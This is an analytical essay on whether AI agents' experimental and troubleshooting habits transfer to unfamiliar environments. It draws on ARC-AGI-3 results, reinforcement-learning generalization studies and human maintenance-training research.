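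The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unfair because Opus 5's official score comes from the harder semi-private games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness. In a reply that The Decoder added to the article, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer but ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considers this acceptable if they report the settings and the costs.

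Harnesses with more specialized help can have very uneven effects. Before the benchmark's launch, researchers built harnesses around three public games, and the foundation tested them on all 25. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The foundation concludes that gains on games the designers have seen don't carry over to unseen ones. But neither game is among the three it lists as targets, so this example suggests that gains carry over to some unseen games and not others.

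### GPT-6 Astra

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that models had solved six of the 25 public games by July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly everything. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's semi-private scores on two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, like OpenAI's two settings.

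| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra generally does better on the Standard harness when it reasons more, although it does worse with low effort than with none. On the Provider Adapter harness, effort hardly matters. One likely explanation is that Astra spends some of its extra reasoning on the Standard harness reconstructing what it had already worked out. If the "none" setting removes private reasoning altogether, preserving that reasoning can't explain the rise from 35.2% to 96.7%, so the longer history and the summaries must account for most of it.

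Better memory can't explain the whole improvement since July, though. Astra must also have played the games better, because GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same advantages when it scored 38.3% on the easier public games.

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

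That result counts only actions, not computation. The maximum-effort run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game if it covered the 55 semi-private games once. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

In its notes on s5i5, Astra used a compact notation it had made up for the game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered plan for changing the lengths of mechanisms identified by colour. Other notes recorded where to click to rotate or lengthen a part. In wa30, a single line gave the turn number, the player's position, which way it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. This goes well beyond noticing that a key makes something move, because Astra picked out the few features of a 4,096-cell picture that mattered for its next decision.

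In a separate set-up called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. It made different tools for each game, including programs to read the board, model the rules and search for a plan. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a program for finding routes, added another for combat and a third for the patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize doesn't compare these runs directly with human performance, because the human testers couldn't run code.

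### Better habits or better abstractions

Astra may have succeeded because its habits of exploring, recording and testing became good enough to solve the games with familiar concepts, or because its training made it better at forming abstractions. The effect of memory fits the first explanation. At maximum effort, the same model's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when the harness stopped discarding so much of its work, so any ideas it needed for the extra levels must already have been within its reach.

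*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, adds some support for this explanation. Both people and language models used analogies with familiar things and inferred some mechanisms before triggering them. Many mechanisms in the current games also cause visible changes close to where the player acts. A player who already understands mirrors, switches and extendable arms may therefore have the right explanation among its initial hypotheses.

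But the models that failed in May presumably had those concepts too. Opus had both halves of the rule in cd82 and didn't put them together. Combining "this key rotates the container" and "that key applies paint" into a rule for reproducing any target picture is forming an abstraction, at least in the sense of a rule that predicts unseen cases. Astra needed rules like this on level after level, so it is hard to argue that habits were enough and that it formed no abstractions. A more defensible claim is that its abstractions were combinations of concepts it already had, which would still limit it in an environment that required a new kind of concept.

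Astra's training isn't public, so Astra may also have practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on a puzzle from an earlier ARC benchmark, correctly named the colours that the benchmark assigns to particular numbers, although its prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. The foundation infers that the model's training data contained many such puzzles. Keeping the test games private prevents a developer from training on those exact games, but not from generating thousands of others with similar mechanisms. If Astra trained on games like these, it could have learned beforehand much of what people had to work out during the test.

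*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* suggests that future benchmarks use mechanisms that contradict familiar experience, which is one way to separate these explanations. For example, a wall might be solid only to objects that have recently changed colour. If Astra mainly selects from familiar concepts, its advantage over people should shrink in such a game, provided people can still learn it. The paper also suggests environments too complex to model cell by cell, where a player would have to decide which details to ignore.

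The current games are simpler than most real environments in other ways. ARC Prize describes them as tightly bounded, with deterministic mechanisms and fixed goals, and doesn't claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence. Determinism makes testing much easier because a single failed prediction can disprove a rule. If a mechanism worked only 80% of the time, an agent would have to repeat its experiments and could easily discard a correct hypothesis after an unlucky result.

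The games are harder than ordinary work in one respect, though, because real systems usually contain something to read. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small programmable keyboard into a game console. The author could find no public instructions. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six working games. This is one anecdote from somebody with early access to the model, but it shows that an agent without a manual doesn't always have to rely on trial and error alone.

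### Making an agent experiment

A developer can build the experimental procedure into the software instead of relying on the agent's habits. Retrodict, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, records every frame of a game and requires each proposed rule to account for the recorded history before the agent makes another move. This would stop an agent from acting on a theory that its past moves already contradict. It might not have helped Opus on the first level of ka59, where the wrong theory seemed to fit.

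*Tycho* (2026) lets an agent write its hypothesis as a program that predicts what each action will do. The agent can try out a plan in the program before acting. ARC Prize lists a score of 100% for Tycho, but only on the public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that there is no complete check on such a program. The program can therefore match everything the agent has seen and still be wrong about the next level.

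Adding more structure around a model doesn't always improve its results. In the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prizes (ARC Prize, 2026), the winning team, Tufa Labs, used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote its own Python code during play. The team found that hand-made tools made its results worse. The third-placed entry included software for generating and comparing several candidate actions, but all of it was switched off in the entry's best run.

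The most detailed evidence on imposed experimentation comes from *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026), which introduces INTERPHYRE, a set of physics puzzles in which the agent places one red ball in a simulated scene. In the catapult level, the red ball has to hit an arm that throws a green ball to a target. The agent can inspect the scene and simulate possible placements before committing to one. It probably knows the relevant physics, but a tiny change in placement can send the green ball somewhere completely different.

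The researchers' method, HExA, has three parts. A language model experiments on a batch of puzzles. A second component, also a language model, compares the successful and failed runs and writes down useful strategies and common mistakes. A retriever then adds the best of these notes to the prompt for the next batch. The model's weights stay the same throughout. After the last batch, the researchers freeze the notes and test the model on new arrangements of the same level.

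Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved no puzzles in the two hardest levels, catapult and pass_the_parcel, when given only a description. When it could experiment but kept nothing from one puzzle to the next, it solved 11% of the catapult puzzles and 20% of the pass_the_parcel puzzles. With HExA, it solved 82.7% and 96%. GPT-6 Astra went from 6% on one level and 0% on the other without HExA to 100% and 76%, respectively, with it.

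One catapult puzzle shows how the notes worked. The target was at 3.50 on the horizontal axis. Following a note about where to start, the agent simulated a drop from a height of −0.5, and the green ball landed too far away, at 4.78. The agent raised the drop to 0.0 to shorten the throw, but the ball now landed behind the catapult, at −0.92. According to another note, large jumps like this mark a region where small adjustments are unreliable, and the agent should try the midpoint. With a drop from −0.25, the ball landed at 3.29, which was close enough for the agent to commit, and the agent solved the puzzle.

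The starting position was content specific to catapults, while trying the midpoint was a procedure that would work in many other settings. Chandra and colleagues also tested Sonnet with the notes but without new experiments. It solved 19% of puzzles across the two levels, and 45% when it could also reason for longer. With the notes and the full set of experiments, it solved 91%. It solved 90% when it had the notes and was told only whether each attempt succeeded, so even very simple feedback was enough once the agent had a good idea of what to try.

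Astra could experiment in INTERPHYRE but still almost always failed without accumulated notes, which counts against the view that its general habits are now sufficient. However, HExA had already worked through other puzzles from the same level, so the comparison partly measures practice. Practice wasn't the only advantage, since Sonnet did better with HExA than with two other methods of storing experience, which reached 62.9% and 49% on catapult. The researchers also concentrated on two levels that every model had failed without experiments, and they don't report human results. These levels may demand precision more than new concepts.

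In a further test, the researchers combined notes from easier levels, removed details such as coordinates, and gave the result to Sonnet before it had tried any puzzles on the target level, catapult. Its success rate on catapult rose from 11% to 44%, a little under half of the improvement it got from notes on catapult itself.

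## Whether the habits transfer to untrained environments

Notes from easier levels helped Sonnet 4.6 with the catapult, but all the levels had the same simulated physics and allowed only one action, placing a red ball. So the catapult was a new task in a familiar environment. The second premise, that troubleshooting routines transfer to environments the agent wasn't trained in, is a stronger claim because those environments can have different tools, observations and rules.

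Suppose an agent has practised on one Linux server and then has to install an unfamiliar program on another. It already knows how to list files, where to find the logs and what an error looks like. If it moves instead to a hospital booking system that it can operate only through forms, it first has to find out where the system reports errors. Better performance on the second server could come entirely from knowing Linux commands, so only the booking system tests whether the agent learned a general routine.

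### Training in one environment and testing in four others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested both kinds of transfer with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per task in five text environments:

- WebShop, a shopping site where the agent searches for a product that fits a description
- SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine
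- TextCraft, a game about crafting items from Minecraft recipes
- ALFWorld, a simulated household with chores such as heating or cleaning an object
- BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the yellow ball".

Training transferred well to new tasks in a known environment. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 when it was trained on the hard tasks themselves.

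New environments were very different. For the same model, trained on all the tasks in one environment, the gains in points were:

| Trained on | Gain there | Average gain in the other four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.75 | 8% |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | 40% |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | 14% |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | 5% |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | −15% |

Averaged over the five rows, the model gained 41.5 points in the environment it trained on and 3.4 in the others, a transfer ratio of about 8%. The smaller model's ratio was about 7%. The ratio is a rough measure, since SearchQA's 40% is high mostly because the model gained little on SearchQA itself.

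Grouping the same scores by test environment is more informative:

| Tested on | Before training | Average after training elsewhere | After training there |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 | 32.5 | 86.5 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 31.1 | 46.1 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | 37.8 | 80.9 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 25.1 | 92.0 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 77.6 | 88.8 |

In BabyAI, training elsewhere achieved about half of what direct training did. In ALFWorld and SearchQA, it achieved nothing on average.

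Xi and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in prior knowledge and interfaces. TextCraft and BabyAI require little background knowledge, so skills learned elsewhere are easier to apply. ALFWorld and SearchQA are strict about the form of an action and give little feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." after every invalid action, so even an agent that always reads error messages would learn very little from them. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, so a new agent has much less of the interface to learn, which may be why training elsewhere helped so much there.

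This account is plausible but incomplete. The researchers classify each environment by five properties, such as whether it checks actions strictly and whether it requires world knowledge. TextCraft and ALFWorld match on all five, yet training in other environments helped in TextCraft and not in ALFWorld. The difference might come from something the classification omits, such as how informative the error messages are.

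The best evidence that a routine transferred is that training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In a recorded example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got irrelevant products, while the SearchQA-trained model searched for the key details and found the right item. The two environments are similar because both involve searching, but searching for the key details is a routine that doesn't depend on the subject.

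Revising a failed search transferred less well. In another example, the model trained on SearchQA failed at first, then made its queries more specific until it recovered. A model trained on ALFWorld repeated nearly the same search and got the same results. It had presumably met many failed actions in ALFWorld, but in this case it didn't show a general habit of changing something after a failure.

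Training in one environment can also hurt performance in another. The larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on BabyAI's lists of valid actions. But the smaller model received the same training, with the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Dependence on the lists therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the smaller model somehow avoided it. Such results may also vary a lot from one training run to the next. The researchers averaged eight attempts at each test task, which reduces random variation in testing but not in training. The conference version of the paper, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, describes transfer to unseen environments as "unstable", which fits the BabyAI results better than the earlier version's "weaker".

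### Adding a second environment

If narrow training is the problem, training in a second environment should help. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model on every ordered pair of environments, one after the other, and its performance in the first environment dropped little. For example, after training on WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly better than the model trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3.

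However, training on a second environment barely changed average performance in the three environments outside each pair. The gain there averaged 3.8 points over all 20 pairs, compared with 3.4 after training on one environment. Results varied widely between pairs. Training on ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.0, while training on ALFWorld and then WebShop cut the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 49.7. The order of training also mattered. The model scored 40.6 on TextCraft after training on BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after the reverse order.

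The researchers also trained on all five environments, both mixed and in sequence, with similar results. This is useful to a developer who knows where the agent will work, but it doesn't test transfer because it leaves no unseen environment.

### When training makes other environments worse

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found performance losses almost everywhere. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory that resembles a harder ALFWorld. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had little performance to lose there, and they prepared two better starting models. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop, and the other was trained to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and recorded runs from ALFWorld and WebShop.

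The success rates below are for the model that began with imitation, averaged over three training runs. Brackets mark the environment it trained on.

| Reinforcement learning on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | (82.5%) | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | (67.0%) | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | (49.8%) | 13.0% |
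| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | (38.2%) |

For one starting model, all 12 scores outside the training environment fell. For the other, four of six fell and two rose by at most 1.5 percentage points.

This conflicts with the small gains in the other study, even for the same pair of environments. Training on ALFWorld raised the WebShop score by 5.7 points for Xi's larger model and lowered it by 7.8 for Liu's. One likely reason is that Liu's starting models had already trained on WebShop and could forget what they had learned. But scores also fell on Sokoban, the only environment in the table that the model hadn't trained on before, so forgetting can't explain all the losses.

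Liu and colleagues looked for what made some training environments less harmful and found two properties that roughly matched the ranking. The first is the amount of information in each observation, which they measured in characters. The second is planning difficulty, which they estimated from the average number of steps in a run, counting each failure as 50 steps.

The model's SciWorld score fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after training in Sokoban and to 10.0% after training in ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld is more similar to SciWorld. Sokoban looks much less like a real task, but the agent has to pick the relevant positions out of a long list of coordinates and plan its pushes several moves ahead. The researchers think this preserves general skills better than ALFWorld's short household descriptions. Sokoban had 3,114 characters per observation and 44.0 steps per run, compared with 1,572 characters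 and 42.0 steps in ALFWorld.

Another problem with the comparison is that the model had learned less in Sokoban than in ALFWorld, so it might have changed less. Liu and colleagues checked this by doubling the Sokoban training to 300 steps, after which the model had gained more there than in ALFWorld. It still scored higher on WebShop than the ALFWorld-trained model (36.9% versus 30.5%), but its SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, slightly below the ALFWorld-trained model's 10.0%. The SciWorld result had been the most striking example of training on a puzzle transferring better than training on a realistic simulator, and it disappeared with more training. With only four environments, many other properties could match the ranking equally well, and the researchers call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

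### Distractors and written reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of information because it is easy to change without changing the task. They added irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training rollouts and kept the goals, actions and rewards the same. For example, an agent that had to slice an apple might also read that the wall was blue.

Compared with ordinary training, training with distractors raised 11 of the 15 scores in other environments, lowered three and left one unchanged. The model that began with imitation scored 25.8% in ALFWorld after training on WebShop with distractors, and 17.0% after training there without them. The 25.8% was the only one of the 15 scores above its level before reinforcement learning, so distractors mostly reduced the harm that training did to performance in other environments and seldom produced a new ability.

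This is still stronger evidence than the ranking, because only the observations changed. It also suggests a low-effort way to train part of a troubleshooting routine, since finding the one useful line in a long installation log also requires ignoring irrelevant text. Developers would have to choose the distractors carefully, though. The researchers suggest, for example, that ALFWorld training could mention a monitor showing a random WebShop page, which would make WebShop a less independent test.

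Written reasoning had larger effects. When the researchers turned off step-by-step thinking, the model that began with imitation still improved by 51.3 points on ALFWorld, but after that training it scored only 1.0% on WebShop, compared with 30.5% with thinking. Training on Sokoban without thinking raised the Sokoban score by 60.7 points, compared with 35.7 with thinking, but led to lower scores in all three other environments. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts that work only in the training environment, which a model can learn when it acts without reasoning. Wang and colleagues' Sokoban experiments also suggested that a loss of reasoning might not show in training scores.

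However, Liu and colleagues turned thinking off during both training and testing. The low scores might mean that the training damaged general skills, or only that the model needs to think in unfamiliar situations. Training without thinking and then testing with it would help separate these explanations. There were exceptions, mainly on Sokoban, where models without thinking sometimes did better.

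### Training a model to explore

All of this training rewarded success in particular environments, and any general habit was a by-product. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained agents specifically to gather information. They built ten groups of text tasks, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, murder mysteries and a customer service problem. In one group, the agent must infer the rule that turns one row of cells into the next, which is fairly close to fluid adaptation.

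The PAPRIKA method trains a model on attempts collected beforehand, unlike the online training in the other studies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made about 20 attempts at most tasks. The researchers paired the best attempt at each task with a worse one, then trained the model to imitate good attempts and to prefer the better of each pair. After training on all ten groups of tasks, the model's average success rate on new tasks from those groups rose by 47% in relative terms.

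Tajwar and colleagues tested transfer by leaving one group of tasks out of training at a time. In the bandit group, the agent gets 20 pulls to find the best arm. PAPRIKA raised the success rate there from 42.25% to 62.25% without any bandit training. Success also rose in the other left-out groups they highlighted, but only minimally in Mastermind, a code-guessing game.

A gain of 20 percentage points in a game the agent had not practised is much larger than most of the gains between Xi's environments. One reason may be that PAPRIKA's ten task groups have similar interfaces. The agent writes a guess or a question and gets a short reply, so it can use a strategy such as ruling out half the possibilities without first learning new controls. PAPRIKA is therefore better evidence that exploration strategies can transfer to new rules than to new tools.

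Even the bandit result might partly reflect interface learning. The researchers counted answers in the wrong format as failures in program-scored games, including the bandit. Practice in the other games could have taught the model to follow format instructions as well as to explore. The bandit test also used a single task, which the model attempted repeatedly.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, apply the older idea of meta-reinforcement learning to a language model. In their method, LaMer, an agent gets up to three attempts at the same task and writes a reflection after each failure. The training credits each attempt with its own reward and a share of the rewards from later attempts:

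credit for attempt n = R_n + 0.6 × R_(n+1) + 0.36 × R_(n+2)

If only the third attempt succeeds, with a reward of 1, the first attempt gets a credit of 0.36, the second 0.6 and the third 1. (The full formula also discounts rewards within an attempt.) Ordinary training would treat the first two as failures, even if the agent had used them to discover how the task worked. LaMer can therefore reinforce an action that was useful only for the information it provided.

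With Qwen3-4B, LaMer beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points in Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in WebShop, with both methods using the same number of attempts per training update. The model evidently had to learn how to use its reflections, because asking the untrained model to reflect made hardly any difference. In Sokoban, it solved 12.1% of puzzles within three attempts with reflection and 12.9% without.

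Jiang and colleagues also report better generalization to harder and previously unseen tasks. But the gains of 11, 14 and 19 points come from environments where the model trained, so they don't show whether the habits transfer to untrained ones. Each new attempt also starts from the same initial state. Software developers can often arrange this with a copy of the system, but an agent that has sent the wrong email can't take it back and try again.

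### Training one missing capability at a time

Another approach is to find out which habits an agent lacks and train them separately. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A language model compares an agent's successful and failed runs to find capabilities that are missing mainly from the failures, and keeps those missing in at least 10% of failed runs. Another model then writes a practice environment for each capability, using the same tools as the target environment. Reinforcement learning produces a small set of extra weights for each capability, and a learned switch chooses among them as the agent writes.

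One of these capabilities closely resembles a troubleshooting routine. In ToolSandBox, a benchmark of phone-like tools, a user asks the agent to turn on the wifi. The tool returns an error message that wifi can't be turned on in low battery mode, and the untrained model stops. The agent should check whether low battery mode is on, turn it off, try the wifi again and tell the user.

Kang and colleagues trained this kind of recovery together with reasoning about dates. The number of perfect runs rose from 19 to 26 out of 129, and the average score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.411 to 0.560. Because they trained both, we can't attribute the improvement to error recovery alone. The practice environment also used the same tools as ToolSandBox, so the result shows that developers can train the routine, but not that it works with other tools. Wider transfer also wouldn't always be desirable.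 Turning off a battery setting is probably harmless, but an agent that learned to remove whatever caused a permission error could do serious damage on a company's server.

A separate experiment did test transfer. It took an agent trained with TRACE for customer service, on a benchmark called τ²-Bench, and tested it on ToolSandBox without further training. The agent's average score was 0.482. Training for ToolSandBox itself gave 0.552 in this comparison, so customer service training achieved about half of that improvement. The number of perfect runs rose only from 19 to 20, so the agent seems to have got further into tasks without finishing many more of them. Ordinary GRPO training on customer service transferred less, with an average of 0.430 and no additional perfect runs.

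The capabilities from customer service included checking conditions before an action and passing the right arguments to a tool, which are useful wherever an agent calls tools. The two benchmarks also present their tools in much the same way, which may have made transfer easier, as with PAPRIKA.

### What thousands of environments might change

A laboratory could see more transfer than any of these studies found, because varied training makes shortcuts less rewarding. An agent that trains only in BabyAI can succeed by always choosing from the list of valid actions. If that list appears in only one of a thousand environments, the shortcut earns little reward overall, while finding out which actions are possible earns reward almost everywhere. The agent should then keep the habits that work across many interfaces.

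Larger models may also start with better habits. Most of the models in these experiments had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and even the 30-billion-parameter models (approximately) that Kang and colleagues trained were small by the standards of frontier laboratories. A larger model is more likely to read an error correctly before any reinforcement learning, so training can reinforce that habit. But it also has more capacity to memorize a separate trick for each environment.

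Broad training coverage could produce the same outcome without any general habit. With thousands of training environments, a customer's software will often resemble one of them. Many real tasks also use a command line, a web browser or a standard format for calling tools, so the agent rarely encounters a completely new interface. That may be good enough for the customer, but it wouldn't help in the rare environment that resembles nothing in training. The second premise's strongest claim is about those environments.

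The public evidence on whether diverse training environments improve transfer is thin and mixed. In Xi's study, training in two environments instead of one added 0.4 points in unseen environments, but two are too few to test diversity well. The best evidence in favour comes from *TRACE*. Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with Agent World Model (AWM), which uses synthetic environments built for general tool use rather than for any benchmark. The model's pass rate on τ²-Bench rose from 32.9% to 38.4%, compared with 37.8% after GRPO training directly on τ²-Bench. Varied practice elsewhere was about as good as practice on the benchmark itself, which is far more transfer than Xi's ratio of 8% would suggest.

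The improvement is nine of 164 tasks, so the estimate is rough. AWM's environments also rely on tool calls. On ToolSandBox, AWM raised the average score almost as much as direct training did (0.504 versus 0.519), but it added one perfect run, compared with three for direct training. Variety alone wasn't enough either. A model trained to imitate a diverse collection of recorded agent runs scored 32.3% on τ²-Bench, slightly worse than before that training.

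Results from frontier models are harder to use as evidence of transfer, because a model such as GPT-6 Astra may have been trained on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. A laboratory could settle much of the question by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total number of rollouts for each copy, and publishing their scores in environments unlike any used in training.

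### Separating a routine from an interface

Even that experiment would not show what had transferred, because almost all the results here are success rates. An agent could keep the habit of reading errors and still fail because it doesn't know the new commands. It could also improve without learning any routine, for instance by formatting its actions correctly. Xi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini classify failed runs. In WebShop, memory problems such as forgetting earlier results or repeating finished steps made up 4.3% of failures for models trained there and 21.9% for models trained elsewhere. Because these are shares of failures, they don't show how often an agent used a routine when it should have.

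A better experiment would train two copies of a model on the same command line, with the same planted faults and the same number of rollouts. The first copy's log would identify the cause of each fault. The second copy's log would contain unrelated text, so that copy could succeed only by trying a few standard repairs. Both copies would learn the commands, but reading the log would help only the first.

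The experimenters would then give both copies a system that works through forms, along with a short explanation of how to use it. This system has an informative error page. They would count how often each copy opens the page after a fault before trying anything else. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Training | Reads the log on the command line | Reads the error page, if the routine transfers | Reads the error page, if it doesn't |
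|---|---|---|---|
| Useful logs | 90% | 75% | 37% |
| Useless logs | 30% | 35% | 35% |

A 40-point gap between the two copies on the new system would be hard to attribute to the interface, because both know the same commands and get the same explanation of the forms. If the first copy also did better on tasks without faults, it would have learned something broader than troubleshooting. Counts should be based on the agent's actions rather than its written remarks, which can mislead.

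The experimenters should also include a system whose error page is useless. An agent with a good routine would read the page once or twice, notice that it doesn't help and try something else. If the agent kept reading, it would have transferred the habit of checking error pages without the judgment about when to use it. Training on BabyAI nearly doubled one model's WebShop score and cut another's by almost two thirds, so the experimenters would need to repeat the training several times, preferably with models of different sizes, before trusting even a large gap.

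## General strategies in human troubleshooting

People who train repair technicians faced the same question long before language models existed. Technicians eventually have to repair equipment their courses didn't cover, so instructors must decide how much time to spend on particular machines and how much on general fault-finding.

Knerr, Simutis and Johnson (1979), in *Computer-Based Simulations for Maintenance Training*, describe US Army training as mostly step-by-step procedures for one item of equipment at a time, which they thought unlikely to transfer to other items. In a year of records they cite from a brigade-sized unit, 42% of the parts that mechanics sent for repair turned out to work. All the parts came from one type of armoured vehicle. Knerr and colleagues also say that staff turnover and pressure from commanders probably contributed to the figure too.

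### What a general method assumes

In 1969 Allen Newell described a group of "weak methods" that apply to almost any problem. They include generate-and-test, in which the solver proposes a candidate and checks it, and hill climbing, in which the solver makes a small change and keeps it if the result improves. These methods need very little information about the problem, but they may take far too long on a large one. Newell argued that generality trades off against power, because a method becomes more powerful by exploiting some fact about the problem and then fails on problems where that fact doesn't hold.

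Repeatedly halving the search space shows the trade-off in numbers. Suppose a signal passes through 64 components in a row. It is good when it enters and bad when it leaves, and exactly one component is faulty. The technician measures the signal halfway along. If it is good there, the fault must be in the second half, and if it is bad, the fault is in the first. If component 41 is the faulty one, the search goes like this:

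| Test | Signal measured after component | Reading | Fault must be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Good | 33–64 |
| 2 | 48 | Bad | 33–48 |
| 3 | 40 | Good | 41–48 |
| 4 | 44 | Bad | 41–44 |
| 5 | 42 | Bad | 41–42 |
| 6 | 41 | Bad | 41 |

Six tests are always enough, because 2^6 = 64. Measuring after each component in turn from the start would take about 32 tests on average.

A technician can run a half-split search without knowing what any component is for, but has to know the order of the components, where to measure the signal, and what a good signal looks like at each point. The readings also have to be reliable. If each has an independent 95% chance of being right, six readings will all be right only 74% of the time (0.95^6), and a single wrong one sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. Feedback loops are also a problem, because a bad signal can travel back to a point before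 the fault.

A technician with more specific knowledge can find the fault in far fewer tests than halving takes. Suppose the technician knows that component 50 causes 90% of failures in this machine and can check it on its own with one test. Starting there takes one test in 90% of cases and about seven in the rest, for an average of 1.6. Unlike halving, which works on every chain, this rule is useless on any other machine.

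Programmers use halving to find which of a long series of code changes broke a program. It works well there because the version history puts the changes in order and an automatic test can distinguish a good version from a bad one. An agent looking for a regression in the map program could therefore follow the method almost mechanically. The unlabelled settings file has no such sequence, so the agent would first have to work out what to divide in half.

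Many other problems are like this. Jonassen and Hung count employee relations managers as troubleshooters because they handle complaints about problems in an organization. A manager can question people and test explanations, but a complaint seldom has a midpoint to measure.

### Practising without the equipment

Researchers can test whether a general skill exists by teaching it with material unrelated to the equipment. Knerr and colleagues describe an experiment in which 42 soldiers learned to read logic diagrams, which show how a circuit combines its inputs into an output. All three groups of soldiers had an hour of instruction. One group also had two hours of practice on diagrams of every difficulty. The other two practiced for only an hour, on the easier diagrams, and spent the remaining hour playing either blackjack or the code-guessing game Mastermind.

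All the soldiers then had an hour to solve 40 new diagrams, and got these shares right:

| Group | Level C (easiest tested) | Level D | Level E | Level F (hardest) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra diagram practice | 89% | 88% | 89% | 74% | 85% |
| Mastermind | 58% | 70% | 79% | 65% | 68% |
| Blackjack | 63% | 62% | 68% | 49% | 60% |

Knerr and colleagues call the logic game an effective substitute for diagram training, partly because the difference between 85% and 68% wasn't statistically significant. That conclusion is much too generous for a study with so few participants. When they counted only the diagrams each soldier attempted, the group with extra practice did significantly better. The Mastermind players did slightly worse than the blackjack players on the easiest diagrams but beat them overall, so an hour of deduction may have helped a little. Reading a working circuit is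 also a different task from finding a fault in one.

William Rouse and his colleagues at the University of Illinois studied fault-finding using "context-free" tasks, meaning networks of components that don't represent any real equipment. In the simpler task, a screen showed up to 49 numbered components with random connections between them. A working component output 1 if all its inputs were 1, and 0 otherwise. One component had failed, and the trainee tested connections until they could identify the failed one. A harder task added a second type of component and feedback loops.

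For some trainees, the computer crossed out every component that the known outputs had cleared. If a component's output is 1, that component and everything that feeds into it work. Without help, trainees had trouble using this information efficiently. Rouse found that people strayed further from the best strategy as the networks grew, and that the computer aid substantially reduced mistaken diagnoses by keeping track of the cleared components.

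For training, it matters more whether people still do better once the aid is gone. Knerr and colleagues summarize five experiments:

| Trainees | Later task, without the aid | Did practising with the aid help? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering students, at their own pace | Simple networks | Yes |
| Engineering students, with 30 to 90 seconds per problem | Simple networks | No |
| 40 fourth-semester aircraft mechanics | Simple networks | Yes |
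| 48 first-semester aircraft mechanics | Simple networks | No |
| The same 48 | Networks with loops | Eventually faster, but with no fewer tests |
| Fourth-semester aircraft mechanics | Simulated equipment | Yes |

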